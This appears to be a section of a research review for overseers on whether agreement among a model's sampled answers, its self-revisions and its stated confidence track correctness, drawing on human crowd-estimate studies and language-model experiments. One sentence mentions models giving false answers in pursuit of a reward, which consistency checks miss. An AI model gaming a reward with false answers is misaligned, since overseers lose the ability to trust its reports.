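van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, studied almost 1.2 million guesses from three competitions held by a Dutch casino chain. Visitors estimated how many small objects, such as pearls or casino chips, were in a large transparent container shaped like a champagne glass. The prize was €100,000, and many people guessed repeatedly. Because a few guesses were enormous, the researchers measured error on a logarithmic scale.

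When the two guesses were made at the same time, their average had a squared error 16–18% lower than that of a single guess. When they were made more than five weeks apart, the reduction was about 30%. The correlation between the guesses fell from above 0.8 to about 0.5 as the delay increased. These reductions look larger than those in the earlier experiments, partly because they are measured against the mean error of both guesses instead of the error of the first. Measured the same way, the results in the table above become reductions of about 15% and 22% for Vul and Pashler and 10% and 16% for Steegen and colleagues. The reduction grows with delay in all three sets of figures, which makes the effect more believable than the original comparison with the first guess alone did.

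One reason for caution is that the casino's visitors chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. Another is that second guesses were better than first ones, unlike in Vul and Pashler's experiment, and players could compare guesses with each other. To separate averaging from learning, van Dolder and van den Assem also averaged each person's guesses in random order.

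They then worked out how many different people, guessing once each, would do as well as one person guessing any number of times. Their model splits the error of a guess into three parts:

error = m + u + v

Here m is the error that the whole population shares, u is the individual's own lasting error, with variance τ² across people, and v is noise that changes with each guess, with variance σ². Averaging unlimited guesses by one person removes only the noise and leaves a squared error of m² + τ². Averaging one guess from each of T people leaves m² + (τ² + σ²)/T. The two are equal when

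T = 1 + σ²/τ²

Averaging unlimited guesses from one person is about as good as averaging one guess each from two people. The limit is 1/r people, as for any correlated average, where r is the correlation between one person's guesses. With learning removed, the limit was 1.46 to 1.57 people, which means that the variance of people's lasting errors was about twice that of their noise. With learning included, it was 1.59 to 2.06. Part of the correlation fades with the delay between guesses, with an estimated half-life of about eight days. Even if a person waited for that part to disappear before each new guess, the limit would be only 1.75 to 1.99 people.

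Asking other people doesn't remove the shared error m either. In the 2015 competition, the geometric mean of all 407,622 guesses (the average on the logarithmic scale) was 86% too high and was more accurate than only about half of the individual guesses. The players all looked at the same kind of container and, on average, misjudged it in the same direction.

### From estimates to confidence

The experiments so far are about quantities, but an overseer also needs to know whether averaging improves a stated probability of being right. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) tested predictions about this in *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges*. The answer depends on whether the probabilities are based on different evidence.

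Suppose two people start with no preference between two answers, see independent evidence, and each conclude that the first answer has a 70% chance of being right. Their combined evidence gives odds of (7/3)², or a probability of about 84%. The average of their estimates is still 70%, which is too low, but averages of this kind are good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Now suppose both people use the same evidence, which supports 70%, but random error leads one to say 65% and the other 75%. The average is again 70%, and this time it is well calibrated. Two estimates by the same person are mostly like this second case, so averaging them should mainly correct the scale of the confidence and add little information about which answers are right.

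In the study by Ariely and colleagues, averaging the estimates of as few as two to six judges brought a substantial improvement. In one experiment, students judged which of two American cities had the larger population, then answered the same questions again later in the session. *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy of Confidence Judgments* (Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) reports that averaging a single person's probabilities gave only a small benefit, because they overlapped more than the probabilities of different people.

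Litvinova and colleagues compared averaging a person's repeated confidence judgments with keeping only the higher one. If the person changes their answer, both judgments are first converted to confidence in the same answer before averaging. For a choice between A and B, 80% confidence in A followed by 60% confidence in B becomes 80% and 40% confidence in A, which average to 60%.

In simulations, averaging improved the Brier score whether people usually got the question right or wrong. The reason is a property of squared error. For confidences f₁ and f₂ in the same answer, the Brier score of their average is always lower than the mean of their separate scores by

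(f₁ − f₂)² / 4

The formula does not include the outcome, so this gain is not evidence of whether the person knows the answer. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and later 70% sure. The capital is Canberra, so the two squared errors are 0.81 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.65. The average confidence of 80% has a squared error of 0.64, which is 0.01 lower, although the person is still confident in the wrong answer.

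Keeping the higher confidence rating is riskier than averaging the two. In the simulations with unrelated judgments, it improved the Brier score by 0.065 on questions that people answer correctly 90% of the time, but worsened it by 0.09 on those they answer correctly 20% of the time. It beat averaging only on questions with a success rate above about 60%. In three sets of real judgments, where the typical correlation between a person's two ratings ranged from 0.5 to 0.85, averaging did better each time. Because people generally can't tell which questions are likely to mislead them, Litvinova and colleagues recommend averaging by default.

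### Confidence that follows the consistent answer

The psychologist Asher Koriat's self-consistency model, which shares its name with the agreement rate, explains why people can be more confident when they are wrong. In this model, a person facing a choice thinks of a small sample of cues, chooses the answer that most of them favor, and bases confidence on how clearly the cues agree. People with similar backgrounds draw on similar cues, so if most of those cues favor the wrong answer, most people will choose it and be more confident than the minority who are right.

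A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that each person considers seven cues about the capital of Australia, and that each cue has a 70% chance of favoring Sydney, perhaps because Sydney is more famous. If people choose the city that most of their cues favor, about 87% will choose Sydney, with an average of 5.2 cues supporting their choice. The other 13% will correctly choose Canberra, with an average of only 4.3 supporting cues. If confidence rises with the number of supporting cues, the people who are wrong will be more confident on average than those who are right.

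Koriat tested whether confidence could be used to choose between two answers from the same person. Students compared the sizes of shapes or the lengths of lines twice, a week apart. On items that most students got right, taking each student's more confident answer gave 82% accuracy, compared with 81% for a typical single answer. On items that most got wrong, it gave 24%, compared with 25%. The differences are tiny, but in the direction the model predicts. Confidence followed the popular answer, so it pointed to the correct answer only when the popular answer was correct.

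Sampling answers from a language model is close to the process Koriat describes, but the cues in his account are hypothetical steps within one judgment. An overseer can count a model's sampled answers directly. In both cases, agreement can point to a wrong answer.

### Guesses that start from the last one

Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn, Nick Chater and colleagues propose an explanation for why a person's successive guesses resemble each other. In their account, people approximate difficult probability calculations by mentally sampling possible answers. The sampling is local, meaning that each new answer tends to be near the last instead of being drawn independently from everything the person considers plausible. This makes the samples autocorrelated. A long run of samples would cover the whole range of plausible answers, but a person who stops after a few may have explored only a small part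 of it.

This is a middle position between Vul and Pashler's fresh draws and the idea that a second guess is just an adjusted copy of the first. A second guess can contain new information and still be pulled toward the first. Such guesses resemble the chain of revisions in the previous section, where ten successive answers can provide only about as much information as two independent ones. The casino results partly fit this account, since guesses made together were the most alike. But the correlation between guesses declined over days and weeks, probably more because of forgetting and new impressions than because of steps in a single chain of thought. Mental sampling and memory may both contribute, and a long delay between guesses does not separate their effects.

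People cannot forget a first guess on demand, and in the casino data its influence took weeks to fade. Clearing a model's context removes the first guess at once, so it cannot anchor the second. Any bias from the model's training remains, just as the casino players' lasting error u remained after the longest delays.

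## How well does agreement among independent samples track correctness?

In most experiments, answers that a model repeats across independent samples are more likely to be right than answers that vary from sample to sample. How much more likely depends on the model, the type of question and how researchers draw the samples.

### From voting to confidence

The agreement rate began as a by-product of a method for getting better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They drew 40 replies at random and took the most common final answer, rather than following the usual practice of taking one reply built from the most probable token at each step. This raised the accuracy of PaLM, a large Google model, on GSM8K from 56.5%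 to 74.4%. They argued that different valid ways of solving a problem lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" found that a language model was right more often on problems where more of its sampled answers agreed, and suggested using the share of matching answers as an estimate of uncertainty. The model's own probabilities were less helpful, because right and wrong solutions had nearly the same probability per token.

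A much larger test found a weaker link. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had drawn from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. They had asked each model the same question 50 times, for science questions from GPQA and mathematics problems from AIME. The rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the most common answer was right was between 0.20 and 0.59 in all 12 comparisons. It was generally higher on AIME than on GPQA. Samples rarely agree by chance on AIME because each problem has 1,000 possible answers, compared with four on GPQA.

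The table shows the results on GPQA. The last column covers only questions on which at least 80% of the samples agreed.

| Model | Average agreement | Most common answer right | Wrong despite 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than mini's did on the same questions, but GPT-4.1 was no more accurate. Ding repeated this comparison on 48 questions with recorded model versions. Both models got 48% right, and average agreement was again 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for mini. One possible cause is that the later stages of training concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but Ding did not test this.

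The 48% error rate is probably higher than a careful user would see, because the participants wrote their own prompts and those for GPT-4.1 did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. In a separate comparison on mini, adding that instruction cut the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%, which is still high for answers on which at least four in five samples agree.

### Grouping replies by meaning

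Counting matches is harder when replies are sentences. Semantic entropy handles this in three steps. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a question about the cancer drug sotorasib. The drug targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model may sometimes answer G12D.

The first step is to sample, say, ten replies to the question "What does sotorasib target?" Suppose all ten are worded differently, but six mean KRAS G12C, three mean KRAS G12D and one names another protein, EGFR.

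The second step is to group the replies by meaning. Two replies belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "It targets KRAS G12C" and "The target is the G12C mutant of KRAS" entail each other. "It targets a KRAS mutant" follows from both but entails neither, so it would form a separate group. A language model judges entailment by comparing each new reply with one member of every existing group.

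The third step is to compute the entropy of the groups. If P(c) is the share of replies in group c, then

SE = −Σ P(c) · ln P(c) = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The entropy is 0 if all ten replies mean the same thing and 2.30 (ln 10) if they all differ in meaning. Without grouping by meaning, these ten replies would also have scored 2.30, because no two have the same wording. Unlike the agreement rate, entropy also depends on how the minority replies split. If six of the ten replies share one meaning, the agreement rate is 0.6, but the entropy is 0.67 if the other four share a second meaning and 1.23 if they all differ.

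This version uses only counts. The standard version weights replies by the model's probabilities for them, and the two perform about equally well.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten replies per question. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping replies by meaning. The average was 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the score. Grouping can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method treated the replies as conflicting.

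Longer texts need more preparation before they can be compared, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. For biographies by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. High entropy across these answers and the original claim suggested that the claim was false.

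Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy detects only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It does not detect mistakes that a model learned from its training data and repeats consistently, systematic reasoning failures, or false answers given in pursuit of a reward. They argue that confabulations were still a main source of error in the models they tested, because a classifier trained on the models' internal activity did worse (0.687), even though it could in principle detect other errors too. This evidence is indirect and comes from models such as Llama 2. The researchers had also removed the background passages that came with some questions, which makes guessing more likely.

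When answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, grouping by meaning adds little. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, computed the plain entropy of five sampled answers on 130 prompts. AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Semantic entropy did no better, which was almost certain in advance because both measures grouped answers by exact match after minor clean-up. AUROC also varied by task. It was 0.96 on prompts with a simple rule to follow, such as writing a sentence without digits, but only 0.68 on mathematics and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions.

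### Agreement in models that reason at length

In reasoning models, verbalized confidence is a strong alternative to the agreement rate. Del and colleagues compared the two in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in other sciences and six in the humanities. They drew ten samples for each question, then repeatedly picked up to eight of them at random to see how the scores improved with more samples. They also tested a combined score, the plain average of the agreement rate and the mean verbalized confidence. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, so guessing would score 50.

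| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Verbalized confidence, averaged | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Agreement rate | 2 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Agreement rate | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Both combined | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Both combined | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

In all three fields, combining both scores over two samples worked better than using either score alone over eight. Compared with a single stated confidence, the combined score over two samples was 12.9 points higher in mathematics and 6.4 points higher in each of the other fields. Increasing the number of samples from two to eight added another 4.2 points in mathematics and about 2 in the other fields.

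Some arithmetic helps to explain this. Two samples either agree or disagree, so the agreement rate can only be 1 or 0.5. If the two samples agree on a fraction a of the questions the model gets right and a fraction b of those it gets wrong, then

AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) / 2

The 70.6 for mathematics therefore means that agreement was about 41 percentage points more common on questions the model got right. This difference is substantial, but the score treats all questions on which the samples agree as equally certain. Stated confidence can rank the questions within each group. Del and colleagues also found that agreement and stated confidence were least correlated when there were few samples, and less correlated in mathematics than elsewhere, which is where combining them helped most. The exact weights made little difference as long as both scores had some weight.

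The field averages have some exceptions. With eight samples, the agreement rate beat averaged verbalized confidence on four of the 17 tasks: AIME, law, physics and engineering. The gap was largest on AIME (90.0 against 81.7), but AIME has only 60 problems, so the uncertainty is wide. Del and colleagues also compared six ways of obtaining verbalized confidence. In mathematics, a plain request did better (73.2) than the prompt used for the table, which asks the model to reflect on its certainty (69.4 in this comparison). Some of the agreement rate's lead on AIME therefore comes from using a prompt that worked poorly for AIME.

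Long reasoning may make agreement a weaker sign of correctness, because a model can settle its doubts within a single sample. Suppose short attempts at one question are right 90% of the time, and short attempts at another give the same wrong answer 70% of the time. Two short samples agree 82% of the time on the first question and 58% on the second, so agreement helps show which answer to trust. If a long sample amounts to making 25 short attempts and reporting the most common result, two long samples agree almost always on the first question and 97% of the time on the second. The agreement rates are then nearly the same, even though the model gives the wrong answer to the second question more often than before.

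The results fit this picture, although real reasoning is not a simple internal vote. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology. For the same number of tokens, the agreement rate was a clearly weaker signal at high effort, while verbalized confidence remained strong. Part of this difference arises because high-effort samples are longer, so the same number of tokens produces fewer of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B provides stronger evidence on GSM8K, where the AUROC of the agreement rate was 57.0 with two samples and only 59.7 with eight. This would happen if most of the answers marked wrong were the same in every sample.

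### Repeated numerical estimates

When the answer is a rough estimate, few samples match exactly, so counting matches is of little use. The natural alternative is to take their average or median as the answer and use their spread as a sign of uncertainty.

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, tested taking the median of a model's estimates, which they called "wisdom of crowds decoding". They asked ten models to estimate, for example, how many marbles fit in a measuring cup, how many vehicles Ford would sell in a coming quarter, and what share of the vote Kamala Harris would win in each US state in 2024. They compared the median of 30 estimates with the most common estimate, the mean, and a single estimate at temperature 0. The median was best or tied for best in almost every case. On the questions about marbles and other small objects, Llama 3.1 70B had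 an average error of 49% of the true value with the median, 107% with the most common estimate and 312% with the mean. A few extremely large estimates can affect the mean much more than the median. For the vehicle-type forecasts and the election, the median of five estimates was more accurate than the most common of 30.

A median cannot remove an error that most of the estimates share. The election forecasts leaned toward the Democrats even after aggregation. In a further test on the 2025 German election, the models did worse and the median helped less consistently.

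Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, put eight estimation problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 times each. They compared the error of the mean estimate with the average error of single estimates. On this measure averaging can never do harm, because the distance from the mean to the truth is at most the average distance from the estimates to the truth. Only the size of the gain is informative, and it varied widely:

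| Estimate | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of blood donated per day | 20% → 9% | 17% → 1% | 65% → 55% |
| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway | 135% → 126% | 421% → 403% | 42% → 41% |
| Average 2024 share price of an unnamed online retailer | 18% → 16% | 26% → 26% | 23% → 23% |

On the median problem, averaging reduced the error by 18% for GPT-5, by more than a third for Gemini and by only 2% for Claude. As with people's second guesses, averaging helps when estimates fall on both sides of the truth. Claude's 30 estimates of a share price had a standard deviation of only $7 around $145, while the true figure was about $185. All 30 were too low, so averaging did not reduce the error. An overseer who took the narrow spread as a sign of confidence would have placed the most trust in estimates that shared the same error.

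Brenne and Meske also asked the models for a 90% interval with every estimate, a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. On average across the eight problems, GPT-5's intervals contained the true value 74% of the time, Claude's 66% and Gemini's 54%. On single problems, the rate varied from 23% to 100%. Averaging the endpoints of a model's 30 intervals for each problem gave a range that contained the true value on six of the eight problems for GPT-5 and Claude, and on five for Gemini.

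The width of the intervals was more useful than their stated confidence level. Wider intervals tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.57 for GPT-5, 0.51 for Claude and 0.28 for Gemini. But these correlations pool all eight problems, so much of the effect may come from differences between problems, such as wide intervals for the subway and narrow ones for a subscriber count. They do not show that, when two estimates are of the same quantity, the one with the narrower interval is likely to be more accurate.

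Repeated estimates also seem to be less useful when a model can't write out its reasoning. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the weight of people and objects from photographs, replying with a number only. For each photograph, they drew 75 samples per model at five temperatures. A model's median estimate was not significantly better than its single estimate at a temperature of 0, but combining different models did help. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that voting helped less when models wrote short equations instead of full explanations, since there was less reasoning that could vary.

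### How the method of sampling matters

The studies in this section sampled at temperatures from 0.2 to 1, so an agreement rate of 0.8 in one study is not equivalent to 0.8 in another. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of a vote changed little with temperature. Temperature may still affect how well the agreement rate works as a confidence score, because a lower temperature raises agreement on both right and wrong answers.

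Short answers cause a different problem. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that when answers were two to four tokens long, 30–50% of a model's ten samples duplicated earlier ones. The agreement rate counts duplicates, so they are not errors, but generating them is an inefficient way to measure a probability. If an answer has a probability of 90%, five samples will be unanimous 59% of the time, and the user then cannot tell from those samples whether the probability is 90% or 99%.

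Their alternative is beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each token (ten in their experiments) and drops the rest. It ends with ten different answers and the model's probability for each. The confidence score is the average similarity between the model's main answer and these ten, weighted by probability. Across six small models, beam search improved how well the score identified poor answers, though the gain was negligible for one of them.

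Beam search ignores every answer outside its list, which introduces an error of its own. If the M answers on the list have a total probability of m, this error is certain to be smaller than the typical error of M random samples when

m > M / (M + 1)

or about 91% for ten answers. Fadeeva and colleagues give a lower threshold of 84%, but their proof assumes that random sampling has the largest error it could have. If the listed answers cover 85% and all match the main answer, while all the others differ from it, beam search is off by 0.15 and ten random samples are typically off by 0.11.

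Beam search lost its advantage for answers of about seven tokens or more, and it can do worse than random sampling on long reasoning. When Wang and colleagues took a vote among ten chains of reasoning on algebra problems, accuracy was 21.2% with beam search and 25.3% with random sampling, because the beam search chains were too similar. Beam search also needs the model's probabilities, which users may not be able to see.

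All the samples share the same prompt, so if its wording pushes the model toward a wrong answer, additional samples will be pushed the same way. Ding changed the order of the answer options in GPQA questions and found that part of the agreement came from the models' preference for certain positions. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, showed that confidence scores can shift when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, even if the scores do well on the usual tests. They studied only methods that need a single reply, so their results do not show how much rewording shifts agreement rates.

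An overseer can partly guard against this by spreading the samples over several phrasings and option orders, so that an error that depends on the phrasing shows up as disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing as an extension of their method and compare it to cross-examination. Rephrasing should probably supplement random sampling rather than replace it. Wang and colleagues tested LaMDA on GSM8K and got 27.7% accuracy from a vote over 40 random samples of one prompt. A vote over 40 orderings of the examples in the prompt, with one reply to each generated without random sampling, got 19.2%.

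### The case for independent resampling

Resampling works with any model a user can query, including commercial models whose internal activity and probabilities are hidden. The answers also don't influence each other, so choice-supportive bias cannot arise.

The strongest argument is that resampling estimates something with an exact definition. Take one reply and ask what share of all further replies to the same prompt, at the same settings, would match it. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats this share, s, as a fixed property of the model. Each further sample either matches or does not, and the proportion that match is an estimate of s that is correct on average. With n further samples, its standard error is

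√(s(1 − s) / n)

When the agreement rate s is 0.6, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.15 with ten samples and 0.05 with 100. A user can decide how precise the estimate should be and draw enough samples to reach that precision. Users can't do this with stated confidence, because averaging more stated figures makes the average steadier but doesn't establish what the figures mean.

The usual agreement rate is too high on average because the user picks the most common answer after seeing the samples. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the true share of each is 50%, but the average agreement rate is 69% with five samples, 62% with ten and 56% with 50. Choosing one reply in advance and counting how many of the others match it avoids this bias.

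*Binary Agreement* also uses the matches to calibrate a score that takes less computation. Its method pools a few matches and mismatches from many questions, rather than drawing many samples for each one, and adjusts the score to fit them. This requires no known answers, so the adjusted score predicts agreement rather than correctness. Agreement did track correctness across 36 combinations of models and question sets, but converting it into a probability of being right still requires questions with known answers. For example, a GPT-4.1 answer with at least 80% agreement on Ding's GPQA questions should receive a confidence of 52%.

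## What does a model's revision of its own answer say about its confidence?

Sequential self-revision has one advantage over any vote among independent samples, because checking an answer is a different task from producing it. Suppose a cyclist rides at 20 km/h for 40 minutes, and a model calculates the distance by multiplying 20 by 40 without converting minutes to hours. If most fresh samples make the same mistake, they will agree on 800 km. Checking the result would probably expose the mistake, because nobody can cycle 800 km in 40 minutes.

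An answer that survives a serious attempt to refute it has also passed a test. How much this should raise confidence depends on how much more often right answers survive than wrong ones:

odds after surviving = odds before × (share of right answers that survive / share of wrong answers that survive)

With two options, this ratio is CL / (1 − CS) in the two-state model of revision. For example, an answer might have a 60% chance of being right, or odds of 1.5. If a check leaves 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones unchanged, and it leaves this answer unchanged, the chance rises to 88%. If the check leaves 90% of wrong answers unchanged instead of 20%, the chance rises to only 61%.

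### How often do models correct themselves?

Researchers disagreed early on about whether methods such as Self-Refine (2023) can find a model's mistakes. According to *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Huang and colleagues, among others, found limits to the reliability of a model's own feedback on reasoning tasks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang and colleagues, studied correction without outside feedback.

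In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much eight reasoning models gain by rechecking their work unprompted. They analyzed 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each model. They used another model to mark every line where a solution reached a possible final answer, and treated the text between two such answers as a reflection. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marks.

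More than 90% of the reflections kept the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how effective reflection is, because it also counts reflections on answers that were already right. Suppose that 80 of 100 first answers are right, and that reflection corrects two of the 20 wrong ones and changes no others. It has then corrected 10% of the mistakes. But 18 of the 98 unchanged answers are still wrong, so the chance that an unchanged answer is right is about 82%, only slightly higher than the 80% for all first answers.

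How much a model rechecks its answer is also a poor measure of how rigorously that answer was tested. The models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones. Training on solutions with many rechecks led to accuracy about 4 points higher than training on solutions cut off at the first candidate answer, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. These results cover only mathematics and models from 2025 or earlier.

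### What happens when a model sees its own answer?

Kumaran and colleagues isolated choice-supportive bias, a model's tendency to favor an answer it has already given, by asking each question twice and controlling what the model saw the second time. Each question gave a city and two possible latitudes. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also mentioned another model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, whose answer supported the first one, opposed it or was blanked out. The researchers invented this other model and chose its answers to suit each condition. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

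On average, Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time. Asking again with the answer hidden is close to drawing a fresh sample, so showing Gemma its answer masked variation that independent resampling would have revealed. When advice opposed the first answer, Gemma changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones.

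Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities that the model gave to the two options, which they had calibrated on other questions. Seeing the first answer raised confidence in it by 0.21 on average. They then compared the final confidence with what Bayes' rule would give, based on the model's first confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. For example, if a model is 80% confident in one latitude and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses the other, its confidence should fall to

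(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The table shows how far confidence in the first answer was above or below this ideal on average.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| None | Shown | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Supporting | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Supporting | Shown | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
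| Opposing | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Opposing | Shown | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

Without advice, the ideal is the first confidence itself, so the second row shows the choice-supportive bias alone.

The models also gave opposing advice too much weight. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. The ratio was 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o, compared with 1.08 to 1.26 for supporting advice. In the example above, a drop 2.58 times as large would take confidence from 80% to 37%, and the model would switch. An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-way choice provides no information, yet when such an adviser disagreed with a hidden answer, Gemma 3 12B usually abandoned it if its initial confidence was below 77%.

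These two biases can cancel out, as the bottom row shows. Gemma 3 27B was almost exactly at the ideal because the confidence it gained from seeing its own answer roughly offset its overreaction to the advice. The advice had the larger effect on GPT-4o, which changed 83.8% of the answers it could see. Without advice, GPT-4o changed 0.7% of the answers it could see and 35.2% of those hidden from it.

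Reasoning does not seem to remove the bias. Across all types of advice, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed 18.1% of its answers when they were visible and 42.6% when they were hidden. But it answered only 150 questions per condition, and OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to measure its confidence. A small DeepSeek model could not follow the advice at all, so its results provide little evidence about the bias.

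Further experiments with Gemma 3 12B showed that the model was not just copying the visible answer. When asked which of two numbers was even, it changed a planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own right answer only 8.8% of the time. The bias remained when the cities were fictional and the prompt listed their latitudes, but it disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. An overseer could therefore try attributing an answer to someone else when asking a model to review it. This may not work as well for long answers, since a model might recognize its own reasoning.

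The second prompt in these experiments included no instruction to check the answer, and every model except o1-preview had to answer immediately. The results therefore show the effect of a visible answer alone, and a careful critique might overcome the bias.

Stated confidence may partly reflect the same attachment to an answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models then saw their answers again and chose whether to give them to a user or reply "I don't know". For four models without extended reasoning, confidence on a scale of verbal labels predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC across eight combinations of model and question set. When confidence was based on token probabilities instead, the difference was close to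 zero or negative in seven of the eight.

This difference could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence perfectly predicts its choice, however often it is wrong. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's choice but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence was also more closely tied to the choice than to correctness in four reasoning models. So when a model states high confidence and then keeps its answer through a revision, an overseer should not count these as two separate pieces of evidence.

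### Can one predict which way the reasoning will go?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, proposed a test for biased reasoning that needs no known answers. It relies on a property of rational belief. If a person expects to be 80% sure of something tomorrow, they should already be 80% sure today. New evidence may raise or lower their belief, but they cannot know in advance which way it will go. If b is the starting belief and Δb is the change, then for every starting value p,

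E[Δb | b = p] = 0

The Martingale Score is the slope M of a straight line fitted to the starting beliefs and changes on many questions:

Δb = β₀ + M × b + error

M should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive M means that beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, the higher they start. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

The test covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models predicted future events, discussed contested opinions from the online forum ChangeMyView, and judged whether a conference would accept a paper. Each model did each task with a prompt to consider that it might be wrong, with a prompt to argue only for its existing belief, and with neither. With chain-of-thought reasoning, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper acceptance and 0.10 for opinions. The prompt to consider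 being wrong made little difference. All three negative values of M came from the prompt to argue for one side, even though that prompt should have caused the most entrenchment.

These slopes describe a single reasoning step, so even small ones can add up over many steps. Suppose that beliefs of 50% do not move on average and that M is the same at every step. Each step then multiplies a belief's distance from 50% by 1 + M. After ten steps, a belief that started at 60% would reach about 64% at the average slope for forecasts and 77% at the average slope for opinions.

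A positive slope does not prove that the reasoning did harm, because the starting belief may have been too cautious. If events that a model first rates at 60% actually happen 80% of the time, the model should become more confident as it reasons. In forecasting, however, combinations of model and prompt with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. A slope of zero went with a Brier score slightly better than a constant 50% forecast would get, and a slope of 0.04 with one slightly worse. This suggests that the models were exaggerating, at least in their forecasts. He et al. did not establish the same link for paper acceptance, perhaps because the conference's own decisions are noisy. The slope also describes a whole set of questions, so it cannot show an overseer which answers to distrust.

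Another weakness is that the test depends on a model as judge. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and estimated the belief at every step. Random errors in these estimates would lower the slope. If the judge overestimates the starting belief by e, the measured change is too small by the same e, because the change is the final belief minus the starting one. High measured starting beliefs then tend to go with low measured changes:

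measured M = [Cov(Δb, b) − Var(e)] / [Var(b) + Var(e)]

If starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the true slope is 0.10, the measured slope would be only 0.035. Because this kind of noise lowers the measured slope, it makes the positive slopes more convincing.

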